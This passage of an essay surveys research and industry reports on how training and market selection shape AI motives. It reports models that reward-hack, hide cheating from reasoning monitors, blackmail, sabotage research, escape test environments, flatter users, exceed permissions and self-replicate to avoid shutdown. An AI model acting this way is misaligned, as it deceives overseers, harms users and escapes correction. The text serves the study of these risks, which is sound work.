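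Outsiders couldn't check this directly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment on four models whose weights anyone can download. They report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that all four learned to cheat when their instructions described the cheats and told them not to use them. When the models knew of the cheats only from about 70,000 training documents, two of the four learned to cheat.

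Cheating sometimes spread to wider misconduct, but how far it spread varied a great deal between models. One of the worst models misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average across six tests. Most of that came from a single test, in which it blamed an innocent colleague 65% of the time. Its average on the other five was 2.4%. A comparison model that had the same training with the cheats disabled also got slightly worse, so cheating may not explain the whole rise in misconduct. In another version of the experiment, the largest model's conduct improved. Training on the documents alone also made two of the models worse before they had cheated, which Anthropic's researchers had not seen in their own models.

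Anthropic's researchers reduced the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour by telling the model during training that taking the shortcuts was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. Strict warnings against cheating had made the spread worse. The behavioral selection model offers a possible explanation. If a model gains by taking a forbidden shortcut, training strengthens whatever made it disobey, but if the instructions allow the shortcut, the model can take it and still be following them. Inoculation prompting limits what a model learns from cheating and doesn't depend on catching every cheat.

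*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger experiment at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's large Opus models on 80 real training environments that they knew were open to cheating, to see what might happen if a company made no serious effort to prevent it. In simulated tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems to steal an answer key and tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in the same tests, which is good evidence that the training caused the change.

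Hacker-Opus seems to have acquired one of the motives on Mallen and Shlegeris's list. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy whoever or whatever was grading it, and it behaved well when there was no obvious grader. Something close to reward apparently became its goal, which is compatible with Turner's argument that reward need not become a learner's goal. Qi and colleagues found no sign that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. That is consistent with Bostrom's argument, since the model's goal didn't extend beyond the task. The case also shows that an agent can do serious damage without a long-term goal.

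### Learning not to mention it

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. This is useful only while the reasoning reflects what the model does. Google found out by accident how training can break the connection. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

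- Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%.
- The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of cheats, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model didn't mention about 11 of those 100 or 46 of the 126, so the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

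In a similar run where the reasoning did not affect the score, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The model needn't have intended to hide anything. The penalty lowered its score for writing certain words, so training made those words rarer, much as selection in Avida favoured programs that behaved differently under test. Lo and Zhao's model also predicts that penalties can favour concealment.

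Other companies have made the same mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to the scoring. It was at least the second such accident at Anthropic. However, *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that in earlier experiments training sometimes made the reasoning less informative and sometimes didn't.

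Models can also learn to write misleading reasoning when training does not penalise honesty. Golechha and colleagues sometimes added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, a common way to keep training stable. With this penalty, models learned to cheat while writing as though they were solving the problem. This may be because ordinary-looking reasoning is closer to what the original model would have written. These models also misbehaved less in other tests than models that discussed their cheating openly.

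### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Training can also improve a model's behaviour in situations unlike those it trained on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used tests in which an AI agent in a fictional workplace could achieve its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging a rival's research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, did something like this in 22% of cases.

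Training the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

Another set of examples did equally well with a twenty-eighth as much text. In these, a person facing an ethical dilemma asked the AI for advice, so the AI did not face the dilemma itself. Claude wrote the advice and then rewrote it to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. The quality of the reasoning in the examples mattered far more than how closely they resembled the test.

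Kutasov and colleagues don't think training taught the model to blackmail people. Nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations, so it learned little about how to behave as an agent with email and other tools. They believe it therefore treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in stories tend to do. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This partly supports Boudry's suggestion that apparently deceptive models are imitating fiction. But an agent with a real email account could still do harm while acting out a story.

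If stories contribute to the problem, better ones might help. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fiction about AIs behaving well. Its rate of blackmail in the test fell from 65% to 19%, even though the fiction wasn't about blackmail. The improvement from this kind of material lasted through later training by reward, but that training was itself meant to make the model less harmful. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its tasks rewarded cheating.

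OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a more discouraging result from a similar idea. A model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests, documents about well-behaved AIs led to about the same scores as documents about badly behaved ones. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so each result may be right for its own setup. OpenAI's researchers call theirs an early result and still hope that other versions will work better.

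The success was limited even within Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on temptations like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on cases like those in a test makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well in one setting will behave well in another.

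### From behaviour to motive

These experiments are better than the comparison with human evolution at isolating causes, because researchers can train the same model twice, change one thing and compare the results. Researchers can then say with some confidence what caused a change in behaviour, but they have much more trouble identifying the motive behind it. For example, ordinary tests of conduct gave little sign that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that models that behave identically in training can behave very differently afterwards, depending on their motives.

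Højmark and colleagues try to distinguish a model's possible motives by instilling contrasting beliefs in it. Changing a model's beliefs about how to earn high scores should change its behaviour if it is motivated by scores, and should affect it less if it is motivated by the task itself. Asking a model about its motives directly is less reliable. Kutasov and colleagues found that even after training on the constitution, models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently.

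We would learn more about a superintelligence from bad results in such tests than from good ones. If a model cheats, we know that its training can produce cheating, but a model that behaves well might be good or might be a schemer that recognises the test, and recognising the test should be easier for more capable models. Kutasov and colleagues say that their own tests can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

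A very capable system might also change its motives after training. The behavioral selection model does not account for an AI reflecting on its own goals and revising them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that models that start out wanting only good scores could develop shared, long-term aims during use, as copies influence one another through shared notes and records. Mallen and Shlegeris add that if AIs come to do most AI development, they might shape new systems in such detail that a theory of today's training would no longer predict the result. None of the experiments tests these possibilities.

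The experiments also don't measure social welfare. "Misaligned" here means departing from what the developers want or what their written principles require, which usually includes not harming people but isn't the same as making everyone's life go well. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an older model, Claude 3 Opus, that schemed in certain situations to protect values concerned with animal welfare. Anthropic has also found that models from several companies secretly sabotaged simulated AI research when they objected to the experiment. Someone who counts animals in social welfare might sympathise with Claude 3 Opus's aims, but if a model hides what it does, people can't correct it when its idea of welfare is wrong.

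## What is being selected among AI systems in use

The effect on the world of the motives a model picks up in training depends on how many people keep running that model and building on it. Companies train many versions that they never release, run a few in very large numbers, and use some to help make the next generation. Researchers can in principle observe this selection today, although the companies keep most of the records.

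### Who does the selecting

A model can leave many copies and descendants without being released to the public. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased system, "Model 2", that its staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Selection in this case rewards usefulness to people who build AI, rather than to customers. If Anthropic trains later models on data from Model 2, they may inherit some of its traits.

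Laboratories also select against some traits. OpenAI paused its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, then built new tests from those failures (OpenAI, 2026, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*). In September 2026, it held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model was more persistent than its predecessors, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The model also reportedly tried to deceive the company's researchers (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

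This fits Boudry's claim that deception lowers a model's fitness, at least when developers notice it. But dropping a model doesn't end its lineage, because the company can reuse most of the data, code and methods to build the next one. Persistence may also be hard to separate from overstepping, because customers want an agent that doesn't give up at the first obstacle, and such an agent can treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

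Customers also favour low prices and few refusals. In early September 2026, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models after complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A model that refuses less is more useful both to a nurse asking about a dangerous dose and to someone planning to poison a person.

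Governments select among AI systems as both buyers and regulators. When Anthropic refused demands from the US Defense Department in early 2026, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. As regulators, governments can require models to pass tests before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends strengthening public institutions to run such tests, and adopting measures that "shift incentives" among laboratories.

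Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further and share the result. People who do this keep the versions that suit them, such as one that runs on a cheap computer, keeps a hospital's records private or never refuses a request. There is little evidence about which of these traits spreads fastest.

| Who selects | Trait rewarded | Whom it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories choosing tools for their own staff | Skill at coding, research and producing training data | The laboratory |
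| Laboratories deciding what to release | Good results in tests, including safety tests | Users and third parties, if the tests are accurate |
| Customers | Low cost, competence, a pleasant manner, few refusals | Users, though not always in the long run |
| Governments as buyers | Willingness to do the government's work | The government, with gains or losses for others |
| Governments as regulators | Passing required tests | Third parties, if the tests are accurate |
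| People who adapt downloadable models | Low running costs, few restrictions | Whoever adapts the model |

Nobody in the table selects for social welfare as such. Third parties benefit mainly when someone tests or legislates on their behalf, as with nuclear reactors.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI has published a detailed account of one case in which selection favoured a trait that was bad for users. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. The update made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

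OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. The update added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that determined the model's score. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

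That happened during the training of one model. Selection among systems came afterwards, when OpenAI compared the new version with the old one by giving it to a small number of users. They seemed to like it. Standard tests of its behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the users' approval, and it released the update.

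By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The company later said it would treat personality problems as a reason to block a release and would add tests for sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had similarly blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

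The thumbs-up rewarded answers that users approved of right after reading them, but the harm might come days later, when someone had quit a job or fallen out with a relative. Approval was therefore only a proxy for users' welfare, and it hardly tracked the welfare of other people, such as the relative, who never rated the answer.

The correction was quick because one company ran every copy. It would have been much harder with a downloadable model, since people who liked the flattery could have kept their copies.

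When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company soon gave paying subscribers access to the old model again. Some compared losing it to losing a friend. In evolutionary terms, a model that inspires this loyalty has higher fitness, even if it has no wish to survive, because its users oppose its deletion.

But the protests don't show that people were defending the flattery. They wanted back a different version from the April update, and many may have missed its warmth, writing style or familiarity. The April comparison is stronger evidence of selection for flattery, because user approval helped a more sycophantic version replace a less sycophantic one, though the new version also differed in other ways, including how it used its memory of earlier conversations.

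### Competition and caution

OpenAI overrode its customers' preferences in April 2025 and lost little by doing so. Hendrycks expects such choices to become harder as competition intensifies, and some people inside the industry think they already have. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, warned that commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors keep companies building systems they can't reliably align (Fortune, 2026).

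The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic illustrates that pressure. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the department penalised Anthropic. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses. Anthropic's refusal changed which model the department used but may have had little effect on what the department could do with AI.

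Companies also account for competition in their safety policies. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model with certain dangerous abilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But it reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since one company's restraint achieves less when others release equally dangerous systems, but it also means that the least careful company can lead the others to lower their standards.

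However, OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026 while its rivals kept going. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had also disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. During the pause, it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

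OpenAI announced that training had resumed in October, after it tightened security. Under its November rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are real burdens, and a company with no freedom to act on its scruples would not have accepted them. But the pause lasted only weeks. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions but neither was stopping. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary.

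Selection may sometimes favour restraint. Business customers have a reason to avoid an agent that enters systems without permission, because they could be liable for what it does. Consumers may also reward a company's principles. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's demands, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. This is thin evidence, because a few days of downloads reflect publicity as much as lasting preference, and customers were rewarding the company's conduct, not a trait of its model. The same article reports that Anthropic had rewritten its safety pledge so that it could compete with its rivals rather than delay risky AI.

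Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, so they had to reassure investors and governments. Such pressure rewards a company for avoiding scandals but gives it little reason to spend money on dangers that outsiders can't see.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen sources familiar with debates about the companies' strongest models. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release these models safely, and some feared that executives would put profit first. Sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy whoever was monitoring them.

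Anonymous employees may not be typical of their colleagues, but Anthropic's spokesperson didn't play the problem down, saying that "the hardest safety work is still ahead". The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI said its new requirements could slow releases. So far, competition has weakened some commitments without removing the companies' ability to slow down, though most of the slowing followed incidents.

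### Institutions that stop needing people

Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That could protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it would also remove customers and many outside testers from selection. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a broader version of this problem in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to consider what people want. Lo and Zhao summarise the concern as people gradually losing influence as they rely more on AI. This can happen without any AI seizing power, and each step can look sensible to the manager or minister who takes it.

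Selection could speed this up by acting on the institutions themselves. If companies that replace their staff with AI grow faster than companies that keep them, such replacement will become more common, even if every AI is obedient. The breeder scenario would continue in name, because people would still formally be in charge, but the choices would increasingly depend on what helped an institution beat its rivals.

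AI laboratories may be an early test. Marks could draw attention by resigning because companies value researchers like him, and executives have some reason to listen to the employees who spoke to Mills. If AI does most of the research, a company will lose less when a worried scientist leaves, so the people best placed to notice a dangerous model would have less power to stop it.

Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial precedent, since rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes often feel less pressure to consult them. Norway's experience suggests that this isn't inevitable, because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and its voters kept control of the money. People may likewise be able to keep their influence over an AI economy if they secure it by law while institutions still need them. For now, as Lo and Zhao observe, humans have considerable influence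 over which AI systems get money, computing power and users.

### How close uncontrolled copying is

That influence would matter much less if AI systems could spread without permission. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems built on downloadable models. They asked each system ten times to set up a separate working copy of itself on a machine it could already use. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. More capable models generally did better, and the success rate was 10% for a model with 14 billion weights and 70% for one with 123 billion.

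The researchers had told the systems to copy themselves, so those trials measured ability. In another scenario, they gave a system an unrelated task and let it discover that people intended to shut it down. In some runs, the system copied itself without being asked. This resembles the self-preservation that Omohundro predicted, but a few runs in a scenario built to invite the behaviour can't show how common it would be in ordinary use.

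A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, set a harder task in which agents first had to break into the other machine. The best downloadable model completed the whole task in a third of the attempts it didn't refuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a downloadable model instead. In some runs, a new copy then made another.

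The test machines were deliberately easy targets with no active defences, and the agents were again following instructions. Some models often refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for example, refused in 46 of 82 runs, which suggests that training can restrain a model from using an ability it has. People who adapt a downloadable model can remove that restraint with further training.

The best downloadable model in Air and colleagues' tests matched GPT-5.4, then about two months old, and beat Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, but was far behind Claude Opus 4.6. On this task, a company that withholds a capable model may therefore gain only months before people can download something similar. A single kind of test can't show how far downloadable models trail closed ones in general.

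AI laboratories now give self-replication less weight when deciding what to release. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped it from the list of abilities that trigger one level of safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a category that doesn't delay a release. Both companies still try to contain their models, but neither policy selects directly against models that can self-replicate.

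None of this amounts to the ecosystem scenario yet, because a feral lineage would need more than the ability to copy itself. AI systems gained that ability from being trained to program well and finish long tasks, which are traits customers and laboratories want.

### Telling selection from other causes

A worrying trait can therefore be present in many AI systems without having helped any of them to spread. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. Agents that share the same weights also share their faults, so these 700 aren't 700 separate pieces of evidence about selection.

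Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a new model attacks outside systems less often than its predecessor in the same test, but its output more often mentions being tested. It may be better behaved, better at recognising tests, or both. Its developer may also have trained it differently or picked the best of several candidates, and only the latter would be selection among systems.

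A formula by the population geneticist George Price separates the effect of selection from the effect of retraining. Suppose two families of models each handle half of all conversations. One flatters the user in 20% of its answers and the other in 40%, so the average is 30%. A year later, the more flattering family handles 60% of conversations, but both companies have retrained their models, reducing the rates to 15% and 35%. The average is now 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 35% = 27%. Without retraining, it would have been 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 32%. Selection therefore added 2 percentage points and retraining removed 5. Someone who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the market had selected against flattery.

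Even those 2 points wouldn't prove that users chose the second family for its flattery. It might have been cheaper. To establish what people are selecting, researchers would need to know:

- how strongly each version shows the trait, including versions that companies rejected
- how much computing time each version gets, inside the company as well as outside
- which models supplied weights, training data or methods to later ones
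- why companies withdrew the versions they withdrew
- how use changes when a company randomly gives people versions that differ only in that trait

Companies already run experiments much like the last of these before releasing an update. OpenAI did so in April 2025, but its account of what went wrong gives no figures for how much more users liked the flattering version. Outsiders could begin with downloadable models, because Hugging Face publishes download counts and often records which model a version came from. Those counts don't show how often people run a model after downloading it, and they don't cover systems like Model 2.
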